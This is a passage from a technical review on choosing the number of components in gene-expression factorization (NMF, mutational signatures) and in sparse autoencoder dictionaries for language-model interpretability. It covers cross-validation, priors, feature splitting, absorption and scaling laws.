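This gave 5 programs for a time series, 8 for brain tumours, 30 for 108 leukaemias and 13 for lung cancers. For a fifth dataset, of head and neck cancers, the two error curves had almost the same slope. Frigyesi and Höglund tried again with only the most variable fifth of the genes, got no improvement, and concluded that NMF was not suitable for these data. It is useful to be able to conclude this, and the knee method doesn't allow it because it always returns a number.

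The comparison still depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Frigyesi and Höglund could read a rank from the smooth curves that the more complex datasets gave with log-transformed values, but they saw no obvious rank with untransformed ratios. The shuffling removes every relationship between genes, including any that come from differences between laboratories or batches, so a program that captures such a difference would pass the test.

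### Held-out data

Statisticians usually guard against overfitting by fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. This is difficult with gene programs because testing them on new cells requires estimating how much each cell uses each program, and that estimate depends on the cell's own gene counts. If the analyst uses all of those counts, the prediction is based on the same values it is tested against. A model with one program per gene would then reconstruct any new cell perfectly. Testing an SAE on new tokens has a similar problem because the encoder receives the whole activation that the decoder reconstructs, although the limit on the number of active features makes a perfect reconstruction much harder.

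Owen and Perry's solution, bi-cross-validation, leaves out some cells and some genes at the same time. This divides the matrix into four blocks:

| | Held-out genes | Retained genes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cells | A | B |
| Retained cells | C | D |

The aim is to predict A without looking at it:

1. Run NMF with K programs on D.
2. Keep the programs from D fixed, and use B to estimate how much the held-out cells use them.
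3. Keep the usages from D fixed, and use C to estimate the programs' weights for the held-out genes.
4. Multiply these usages by these weights, and compare the result with A.

The analyst repeats this until every entry has been in A once, adds up the squared errors, and chooses the K with the smallest total.

In the earlier example with three cells and four genes, suppose we hold out cell 3 and gene A, so the value to predict is 2. With K = 2, NMF recovers both programs from cells 1 and 2 and genes B, C and D. The retained genes in cell 3 show that it uses each program once. Gene A's values in cells 1 and 2, which are 6 and 0, show that its weight is 2 in program 1 and 0 in program 2. The prediction is therefore 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, the correct value. With K = 1, the same steps predict 0.84. In noisy data, too large a K also predicts badly, because the surplus programs fit noise in the retained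 data that is unrelated to the noise in the held-out data.

For data without noise, Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if the full matrix and D both have rank K. They prove this for the singular value decomposition (SVD), the factorization behind principal component analysis, and extend it to NMF when the factorization of D is unique. For the SVD on noisy data, *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) derives the best size for the held-out block and proves a weak form of consistency. For NMF on noisy data, the evidence comes from simulations.

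These simulations also show that the K that predicts best need not be the true number of components. Owen and Perry simulated word counts from three topics plus a constant background, which makes the true rank 4. NMF came closest to the true averages with 3 components. Bi-cross-validation chose 3 when it divided the rows and columns into two or three groups each. With five groups each, it chose 4, and the error was about 50% higher. The best K and the true number were much further apart in a simulation for the SVD, with 50 equally strong components and a total signal one tenth as strong as the noise. There, the best approximation to the signal used no components. Of the six methods compared, using small held-out blocks came closest to the true number, with an average choice of about 43, but gave the worst approximation.

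Bi-cross-validation can also miss rare programs. If every cell that uses a program is in the held-out block, the program doesn't appear in D, so including it can't improve the prediction. Owen and Perry note that the method might therefore underestimate K in data with many small, tight clusters. An SAE dictionary contains many features that fire on very few tokens, so the same bias would favour dictionaries that are too small.

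On real data, the minimum can be hard to locate. Owen and Perry applied the SVD version to 133 samples of human kidney tissue, measured with 44,928 gene probes. The error was lowest at 41 components, but many other values gave almost the same error.

### Holding out single counts

*SUITOR* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) chooses the number of mutational signatures by holding out scattered entries instead of blocks. It uses the same 96 types of mutation as Alexandrov and colleagues. In each tumour, it holds out the counts for roughly every tenth type, starting from a different type in each successive tumour. It repeats this ten times so that each count is held out once. Every tumour stays in the fit, so the analyst can estimate how much each signature contributes to that tumour.

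Ordinary NMF can't run on a matrix with gaps, so SUITOR fills each gap with a first guess. It then fits the signatures, replaces the guesses with the fitted values, and repeats until the solution converges. It does this from 300 random starts and keeps the best fit to the retained counts. It then measures this fit's prediction error on the held-out counts and selects the number of signatures with the smallest error.

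SUITOR treats each count as a Poisson variable in both steps. This is the standard model for counts of independent random events, and its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 100 usually falls within about 10 of that. Held-out selection therefore still needs a noise model, but the choice of number depends less on it, because surplus signatures still have to help predict counts left out of the fit.

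### Priors that remove unneeded programs

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) avoids fitting a separate model for every K. The analyst starts with more programs than the data should need and places a prior, a distribution representing assumptions made before seeing the data, on their usages. The prior shrinks the usages of unneeded programs almost to zero, and the number of programs that remain is the estimate of K.

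Zito and Miller (2024), in *Compressive Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures analysis*, start with 20 signatures. Each signature k has a relevance weight μₖ, which sets its expected usage across all tumours. A prior pulls every weight towards a tiny value ε, such as 0.001. Given the current usages, the expected relevance weight is

wε + (1 − w)θ̄ₖ, where w = N₀ / (N₀ + N)

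Here θ̄ₖ is the average usage of signature k, N is the number of tumours, and N₀ is the strength of the prior, expressed as a number of tumours. If N₀ is fixed at 10, the prior has half the influence in a study of 10 tumours but only 1% in a study of 990. A surplus signature that fits a little noise can then remain in the model in the larger study. Zito and Miller prevent this by setting N₀ equal to N, so the prior keeps half the influence however large the study is.

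They support the method with theorems about what happens to the usages as the data grow. According to this theory, a signature stays only if it accounts for more than a certain average number of mutations per tumour. This threshold is a parameter of the prior, which they recommend setting to 1. The analyst therefore chooses the minimum size of a signature instead of choosing K. Their evidence that the method tolerates a slightly wrong noise model comes from simulations.

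Lee and colleagues criticise SignatureAnalyzer, an older and widely used ARD method, for being sensitive to its prior settings. When they simulated tumours with a single signature, SignatureAnalyzer found a second, false one in 17 of 20 datasets.

### When the model is wrong

A wrong noise model can also produce a false signature. If counts vary more than the model allows, an extra signature can account for some of the excess variation. More data may make this worse, because even a tiny improvement in fit becomes statistically convincing.

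The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) shows why. It adds a component only if the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, exceeds ½ log N for each new parameter, where N is the number of observations. Suppose a spurious component improves the log-likelihood by an average of 0.001 per observation. With 1,000 observations, the total gain is 1 and the penalty is about 3.5 per parameter, so BIC rejects the component. With a million observations, the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is only about 6.9 per parameter, so BIC accepts the component unless it has more than about 145 parameters.

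Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove a general result of this kind. A finite mixture model assigns each observation to one group and assumes a shape, such as a Gaussian bell curve, for every group. If no finite number of groups with the assumed shape reproduces the true distribution exactly, but enough of them can come as close as one likes, then the probability that the model assigns to any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow without limit. The assumed shape must also meet some regularity conditions, which Gaussians satisfy. For example, if a true group has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, two Gaussians fit it better than one, three fit better than two, and no finite number fits exactly. Putting an upper limit on the number doesn't help, because the estimate then typically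 settles at the limit.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with simulated and real data. When they simulated two Gaussian groups and replaced only 1% of the observations with draws from another distribution, the estimated number of groups grew with the sample size. They also fitted Gaussian mixtures to gene expression in 3,008 cells from the mouse brain. The estimated number of groups matched the accepted number of cell types when they used 100 cells, but kept growing as they used more.

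The theorem doesn't cover SAEs or NMF, where each cell can use several programs at once. For NMF, the evidence that a wrong noise model inflates K comes mainly from simulations. In *Model selection and robust inference of mutational signatures*, Pelizzola, Laursen and Hobolth (2023) simulated counts with negative binomial noise, which has mean μ and variance μ + μ²/α. With α = 200, a count that averages 100 has a variance of 150 instead of the Poisson value of 100. When they analysed such data with a Poisson model, BIC and the related Akaike information criterion (AIC) never found the true number of signatures, while their cross-validation procedure, SigMoS, found it in at least 85% of runs. With a negative binomial model, all three did well. When the excess variation was stronger, AIC and BIC with a Poisson model greatly overestimated the number.

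Choosing a better noise model only helps if the analyst knows what is wrong with the old one. Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, instead reduce the influence of the data. Bayesian methods normally multiply the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. A power posterior first raises the likelihood to a power ξ between 0 and 1:

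power posterior ∝ likelihood^ξ × prior

With ξ = 0.1, an extra signature must improve the fit ten times as much to have the same effect. The power has to suit the dataset, because fixing it at 0.1 is like using a tenth of the data, and the problem described by Cai and colleagues would still appear once the dataset was large enough.

Xue and colleagues choose the power by simulation. They fit known signatures to the real tumours and use the fit to generate four artificial datasets. One follows the Poisson model exactly. Each of the other three departs from it in one way: 2% of the mutations come from contamination, the signatures differ slightly between tumours, or the variance is twice the mean. They then select the largest power that recovers as many of the known signatures as possible without adding false ones. In their simulations, this recovered more true signatures than SignatureAnalyzer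 or SigProfilerExtractor, a successor to the stability procedure of Alexandrov and colleagues. The calibration relies on a catalogue of known signatures, and SAE researchers have no comparable catalogue of language model features.

### What happens when the criteria disagree

Lee and colleagues compared four methods on two datasets. The first came from human stem cells exposed to known mutagens, which gave 11 true signatures to look for. The second came from 194 breast tumours, where the true number of signatures is unknown, so Lee and colleagues checked which signatures also appeared in a separate study of 440 breast tumours.

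| Method | Main criterion | True signatures found in the stem cells, of 11 | Signatures found in 194 breast tumours | Of these, found again in 440 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUITOR | held-out counts | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| SignatureAnalyzer | ARD | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| signeR | BIC | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| SigProfilerExtractor | stability and error | 5 | 8 | 7 |

SUITOR did best on the stem cells in a comparison by Lee and colleagues, who developed it. They counted an estimated signature as a match if its cosine similarity to a true signature was at least 0.8. But when they raised the threshold to 0.9, SUITOR tied with SignatureAnalyzer at 7 matches, ahead of signeR with 6 and SigProfilerExtractor with 5.

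On the breast tumours, the methods agreed better on the signatures that recurred in the second study than on the total number. SignatureAnalyzer found three more signatures than SUITOR, but no more of its signatures recurred. *bayesNMF* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other tumour data, where SignatureAnalyzer frequently estimated twice as many signatures as the paper's own Bayesian method. A signature that doesn't recur may still be real, since the two groups of patients may have differed. SUITOR found four signatures in the second study's 440 tumours that it had not found in the first study's 194, perhaps because the second study was larger.

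Even a single criterion can give different numbers of components when the details of the factorization change. Owen and Perry applied bi-cross-validation to 3,778 students' answers to 260 test questions. They got 14 components with the SVD version. With the NMF version, they got 17 when they required the predictions for the held-out block to use non-negative factors, and 11 when they didn't.

Other disagreements arise because the criteria measure different things. For the 108 leukaemias, Frigyesi and Höglund's comparison with shuffled data gave 30 programs, while the cophenetic coefficient, which measures stability, gave 5 groups of patients. Twelve of the 30 programs were significantly enriched for genes known to share a function, and several covered different parts of the immune response. A researcher could reasonably use 5 to classify patients but would need more to study those immune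 processes.

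## What happens to the features when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting, in 2023, after training SAEs of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer. Their clearest case was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

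One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly and found readable text. At least the split between letters and digits affected the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token of digits is never followed by another, and the digit feature made further digits less likely.

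Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find an idealized set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries represent the same features more coarsely. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one. Their own results were a little messier, since features sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they did not form a tree.

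Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet too. A "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the larger dictionaries also had features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those it mentioned rarely usually did not. Larger dictionaries had features for elements mentioned less often.

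The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

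A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City. A larger dictionary might then add a New York City feature that contains no new information.

### Why a sparsity limit rewards narrower features

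The sparsity penalty favours one "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, because the single feature needs less total activation. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but the combined feature takes up one of the k slots instead of two, and using the free slot for another feature can lower the reconstruction error.

This saving is possible even if blue squares have no special role in the network, but it requires room in the dictionary. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, separate features take up 200 places, while features for every pair take up 10,000. A larger dictionary can therefore hold more of these combinations.

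Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out where this process ends for an idealized SAE that finds the best feature strengths for each activation instead of predicting them with an encoder. If two features are active on one activation and the dictionary has room for another, a new feature pointing at that activation can rebuild it with less total strength. A large enough dictionary is therefore best when it has one feature for each ray in the data. A ray is a set of activations that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset, at any distance.

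Splitting can stop early if the data have few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. The number of rays can differ from the number of concepts. For example, three colours and three shapes make six concepts but nine rays, one for each combination. In a language model, few activations are likely to share a ray exactly, so splitting could continue far beyond the size of any dictionary anyone could train. This counts against Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, since an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would approach a list of the activations.

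### Absorption

An SAE can save an active feature in the same way when one concept always comes with another. The word "short" starts with S, so an ideal SAE would use two features on it, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that SAEs often use only the second. The "short" feature then includes the "starts with S" direction, and the general feature doesn't activate on that word. They called this "feature absorption".

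They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss. Let u₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and u₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The two features then have these encoder and decoder vectors:

w₁ = u₁ − δu₂, v₁ = u₁

w₂ = u₂, v₂ = u₂ + δu₁

On "short", the activation is u₁ + u₂. The general feature fires with strength 1 − δ and the specific one with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

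(1 − δ)u₁ + (u₂ + δu₁) = u₁ + u₂

This is exact for every δ. On other words that start with S, the general feature fires with strength 1 and the specific one is silent, which is also exact. If a share p of tokens has both concepts and a share q has only the general one, the average total strength is

p(2 − δ) + q

The total falls as δ rises, so the sparsity penalty favours complete absorption. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, p was 0.05 and q was 0.20, so the total falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Their proof leaves out the length of the decoder vectors, which grows with absorption. Templeton and colleagues use a penalty that includes this length, and under it the total still falls, but only to about 0.27.

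The toy model had four concepts and the SAE had four features, so the dictionary was the right size. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Knowing the true number of concepts would therefore not have prevented absorption.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs using a concept with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a word starts with that letter, and then looked for SAE features that made the same classification.

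One SAE had a feature that picked out words starting with S fairly well but missed "short". A feature for the word "short" fired there instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe for "starts with S" was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect, so the model's answer depended on the "starts with S" component that the feature had absorbed.

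They had to separate absorption from ordinary splitting, which can be harmless. One SAE, for example, had a feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. They counted features as a split if adding one more to a classifier raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these features. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

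The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for two other language models. Their rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the general feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction. But spelling may be especially prone to absorption, because every feature for a particular word implies a first letter, and few other concepts cover so many narrower ones.

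According to Dorrell, splitting and absorption both remove nested features from a dictionary. In the idealized problem, a feature that fires only when another is active can't be part of an optimal dictionary, unless the two point in the same direction. Splitting replaces "dog" with breeds, while absorption narrows it to "any dog without a feature of its own". Dorrell tested the conditions for an optimal dictionary on 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. No pair of features broke them on the kind of text used in training, but some pairs did on French and German text and on computer code. The absence of nested features in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the language model lacks nested concepts.

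### Separating new features from finer ones

A larger dictionary may contain both new information and finer versions of old features. To find out how much there is of each, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the inserted feature had supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

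The result depended largely on how closely the inserted feature matched an existing one. Leask and colleagues compared decoder vectors and found that inserting a feature tended to lower the error if its best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7, and to raise it if the match was closer. They used this threshold to divide the larger dictionary into novel features and reconstruction features. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was nearer 0.4, so it has to be set separately for each model.

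In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were novel compared with an SAE with 768. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. When the two SAEs were the same size, by comparison, 94% of features had a match above 0.7. One novel feature fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Both SAEs reconstructed text with this phrase less well than other text, but the gap was twice as large for the smaller one.

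Leask and colleagues then replaced groups of features in the smaller SAE with the reconstruction features that matched them. This almost always lowered L0, as one would expect if the finer features represented the same information with fewer active at once. Some reconstruction features closely matched several features in the smaller SAE, which suggests that each combined those features.

The cosine threshold can miss such combinations. A feature that is an equal mix of two orthogonal directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. An equal mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three directions. Inserting the feature and measuring the error is a better test, though it is slower when there are thousands of features to check.

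### Taking features apart

To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE reconstructed each feature's decoder vector by combining about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304.

Many of the parts were interpretable. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check this across 1,000 features, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of each feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

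The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the closest feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Many features in the large dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of features that a much smaller dictionary already has.

The features aren't entirely combinations of the meta-SAE's parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in their decoder vectors. The parts of the Einstein feature would also describe Max Planck fairly well, and whatever distinguishes the two may lie in the unexplained 45%. A meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and sparsity limit, so its parts could be combinations too.

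### Merging in small dictionaries

Small dictionaries have a different fault, which can keep their broad features from being clean. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features for all the concepts tends to mix several correlated concepts into one feature. They call this hedging because the feature represents several concepts imperfectly instead of one well.

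The cause is the reconstruction error. In the simplest example from Chanin and colleagues, an SAE has one feature and the data have two concepts. The first is present in 25% of activations, and the second is present in a fifth of those and never elsewhere. The clean solution represents only the first concept, which gives an average squared error of 0.050 without the SAE's offset. Tilting the feature slightly towards the second concept makes the reconstruction worse when the first occurs alone but better when they occur together. The best tilt gives the second concept about 0.24 times the weight of the first and lowers the error to 0.038. In the SAE they trained, the second concept had about a quarter of the first one's weight.

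Any kind of correlation between two concepts can cause this mixing. If they tend not to occur together, the feature for one picks up a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing when the correlation is weak and positive, but not when it is negative or when one concept implies the other. Giving the SAE a second feature solved the problem for concepts that were only correlated, but when one concept implies the other, the second feature replaces merging with absorption.

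To look for merging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 features and continued training. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that now had its own feature, its decoder vector should move along the new feature's direction. They measured this movement, subtracted the movement expected along random directions, and compared the result with that of a copy trained for equally long without new features.

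In Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionary sizes from 128 to 65,536. Merging was much greater with 4,096 features or fewer, and it declined as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. In one case they added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

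Merging is worse in small dictionaries and absorption is worse in large ones, so changing the size reduces one problem but worsens the other. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries inside a larger one, so they reduce absorption but make merging worse.

### The effect of a wrong L0

All of these comparisons also depend on L0. Researchers have often treated L0 as a matter of preference between simpler descriptions, which a lower L0 gives, and better reconstructions, which a higher L0 gives. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

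An SAE with the right dictionary size can still learn mixtures of concepts if its L0 is wrong. In one simulation, the activations were built from 50 concepts, with 11 present on average, and each SAE had 50 features. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered every concept. With L0 at 18, some features became mixtures but many were still correct. With L0 at 5, every feature was a mixture of correlated concepts.

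Reconstruction error could not reveal the problem, because at an L0 of 5 the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true concepts (4.88). When too few features are allowed to fire, a feature that mixes several correlated concepts can partly make up for the features that can't fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local optimum, so training moves away from it. In a smaller simulation with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and it still ended with mixed features.

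Starting with too high an L0 is safer than starting with too low an L0. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 without knowing the true concepts by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. Features that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest at the correct L0, as it was in the simulation. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 with the lowest average matched the one at which small sets of features best predicted labelled concepts. By this standard, the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

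The correct L0 may depend on the dictionary, since a blue square takes two features in the smaller dictionary of colours and shapes but only one in the larger dictionary of combinations. If an analyst compares the two with L0 fixed at 1, the larger dictionary will look better because the smaller one can't use two features at once. A low L0 also makes absorption more common and can make merging somewhat worse, although Chanin and colleagues found that dictionary size had a much greater effect on merging. Features that look wrong may therefore result from a poor choice of size, L0, or both.

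### Comparison with splits and merges in NMF

Gene programs can also split and merge, either between runs with the same K, as in the cNMF simulations, or when K changes, as with the leukaemia samples. Programs merge at a small K for much the same reason that features merge in a small SAE. Both methods lower their error by making one program or feature cover several things.

Splitting and absorption differ more. Suppose all the immune cells in a dataset express a shared set of genes, and T cells also express a second set. With K = 2, NMF can return one program for the shared genes and another for the T-cell genes. It can also return one program for the shared genes and another that contains both sets, in which case T cells need not use the shared program. The second solution is the equivalent of absorption. Both solutions fit the data exactly, and plain NMF has no other criterion for choosing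 between them, so different runs may return different ones. Comparing the runs would show that the data don't determine the solution.

An SAE's sparsity limit favours the second solution. Independently trained SAEs could therefore all learn a "starts with S" feature that misses words such as "short", and comparing the SAEs with each other would not reveal the fault.

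## Does reconstruction error point to a right dictionary size?

As with gene programs, choosing the size with the lowest error usually means choosing the largest size tried. Researchers therefore need another sign that the dictionary is large enough, such as an elbow in the plot of error against dictionary size or a rise in the error on held-out data. These signs may not appear, depending on how the error changes as the dictionary grows.

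### How the error falls

Researchers at OpenAI measured this on GPT-4 in 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features and found that the error follows a power law plus a constant:

error = A·F^(−α) + e

The error here is the share of the variance left unexplained. All three constants depend on k, the number of features active on each token:

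ln A = −0.50 + 0.26 ln k

α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

ln e = −1.32 − 0.085 ln k

With k = 50, this gives 1.68·F^(−0.181) + 0.19. Doubling the dictionary size lowers the first term by about 12%, and halving that term takes a dictionary about 46 times as large. The constant 0.19 is the share of the variance that would stay unexplained however large the dictionary. The formula holds only when k is much smaller than d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

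Gao and colleagues were at first unsure that the error should have a floor. The floor can't be a true limit because, as they point out, an infinitely large SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a feature in every direction, though it would have no structure to interpret. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, for which α would be close to zero. The error from this noise would fall so slowly with dictionary size that it would look constant at the sizes they tested.

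They also warn that comparing errors between dictionary sizes isn't fair, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Even so, their largest SAE left out a lot that GPT-4 uses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Later work has confirmed the general shape but not the constants. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted power laws to 844 published SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. At k = 50, α was high in the first layers, lower in the middle, and highest about five-sixths of the way through. At that depth, where Gao and colleagues also took their activations, α was within about 0.03 of their 0.181. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers, because most layers had SAEs of just two sizes. Training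 budgets also differed between sizes, which may have affected the exponents.

### Why a power law has no elbow of its own

The knee method picks the point farthest below a straight line between the ends of the error curve. If a researcher tries sizes from a to b, that point is where the curve is as steep as the line:

αA·F^(−α−1) = A(a^(−α) − b^(−α)) / (b − a)

Solving for F gives the size that the method picks:

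F\* = [α(b − a) / (a^(−α) − b^(−α))]^(1/(1+α))

A and e have dropped out, so the answer depends only on the exponent and the range. With the smallest size set to 1, it moves as follows:

| Largest size tried | Elbow if α = 0.5 | Elbow if α = 0.181 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| 256 | 26.4 | 37.8 |

The elbow's position also depends on the scale of the axes. SAE researchers often plot size on a logarithmic axis, which moves the elbow from 26.4 to 8.7 when α = 0.5 and the largest size is 256. If they subtract the floor from the error and make both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow.

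Without that subtraction, the logarithmic curve does bend at a size that doesn't depend on the range. It bends where the power-law term has shrunk to the level of the floor, which by Gao and colleagues' formula happens at roughly 160,000 features for k = 50 and 240,000 for k = 32. But the dictionary is not complete at that size, since a larger one could still remove up to half of the remaining error.

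Researchers still choose sizes by looking for a compromise within a short range. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained SAEs on networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They tried dictionary sizes of 8d, 16d and 32d, and chose 16d. If the error followed a power law with any exponent between 0 and 1, the knee method would give a size between 16d and 17.3d for this range, close to the middle option, even if that size were not special.

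Ahmed and colleagues considered the features as well as the error. The smallest dictionary had broader features that were harder to interpret, and the largest had many more dead ones. However, the number of dead features depends heavily on the training method. Only 7% were dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million features, compared with about 65% in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. With a better training method, Ahmed and colleagues' largest dictionary might therefore have looked acceptable.

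*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) describes a similar choice for networks that store images by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. It compares dictionaries of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features and selects 4,096. Reconstruction barely improved beyond 2,048, so an elbow rule would have led to a smaller dictionary. The deciding criterion was how small an area of the image each feature covered. That area shrank with every increase in dictionary size, so the criterion would have led to 8,192 and doesn't explain the choice of 4,096.

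An elbow can also appear because training stopped too early. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of four sizes on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an average L0 of 32. These are the best explained variances they reached:

| Training tokens | 16,000 features | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
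| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

In the top row, the gain drops from 0.022 to 0.004 after 32,000 features, which looks like an elbow. With ten times as much training, the same two gains are 0.028 and 0.022, and the elbow disappears. Larger dictionaries need more training to reach their best reconstruction, so a researcher with little compute is likely to find an elbow at too small a size.

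### Held-out and shuffled activations

Genomic researchers look for the point where adding programs makes predictions on held-out data worse. Koriagin and colleagues measured all their errors on a million held-out tokens, and their best explained variance rose with every doubling in size at every training budget. They came closest to a decline when they trained on only 1 million different activations, repeating each 128 times. Explained variance was 0.580 with 16,000 features, 0.587 with 32,000 and 0.586 with 64,000. The drop from 32,000 to 64,000 is too small to mean much.

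SAEs are less likely to fit noise. A gene expression dataset may have a few dozen tumours or a few thousand cells, but anyone with access to a language model can generate almost as many activations as they want. In the largest SAE that Koriagin and colleagues trained, the average feature was active more than 300,000 times during training, so it was unlikely to memorise individual examples.

More data wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that some features combine real concepts. A "blue square" feature will describe blue squares in new text just as well as in the training text, so held-out data can expose features that fit noise but not combined features. Bi-cross-validation, which would hide some entries of each activation from the SAE and then predict them, has the same weakness, because a combined feature would predict the hidden entries of a blue square correctly.

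Comparing the error with that on shuffled data, as Frigyesi and Höglund do for gene programs, would probably lead us to choose a very large dictionary. Shuffling each entry of the activation vector among tokens would remove the relationships between entries and leave something close to unstructured noise. If Gao and colleagues are right that α is near zero for noise, adding features would hardly reduce the error on the shuffled data. The error would then keep falling faster on the real data over a wide range of sizes. Shuffling would also destroy both single concepts and combinations, so we couldn't use the comparison to distinguish them.

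A more useful baseline would keep the concepts but remove any relationship between them. A researcher could take the features of a small SAE, shuffle each feature's strengths among tokens, and add the features up again to make artificial activations that contain no concepts beyond those in the small dictionary. If a larger SAE reconstructed these activations better, the improvement would have to come from splitting or combining the old features. The researcher could then compare it with the improvement on real activations.

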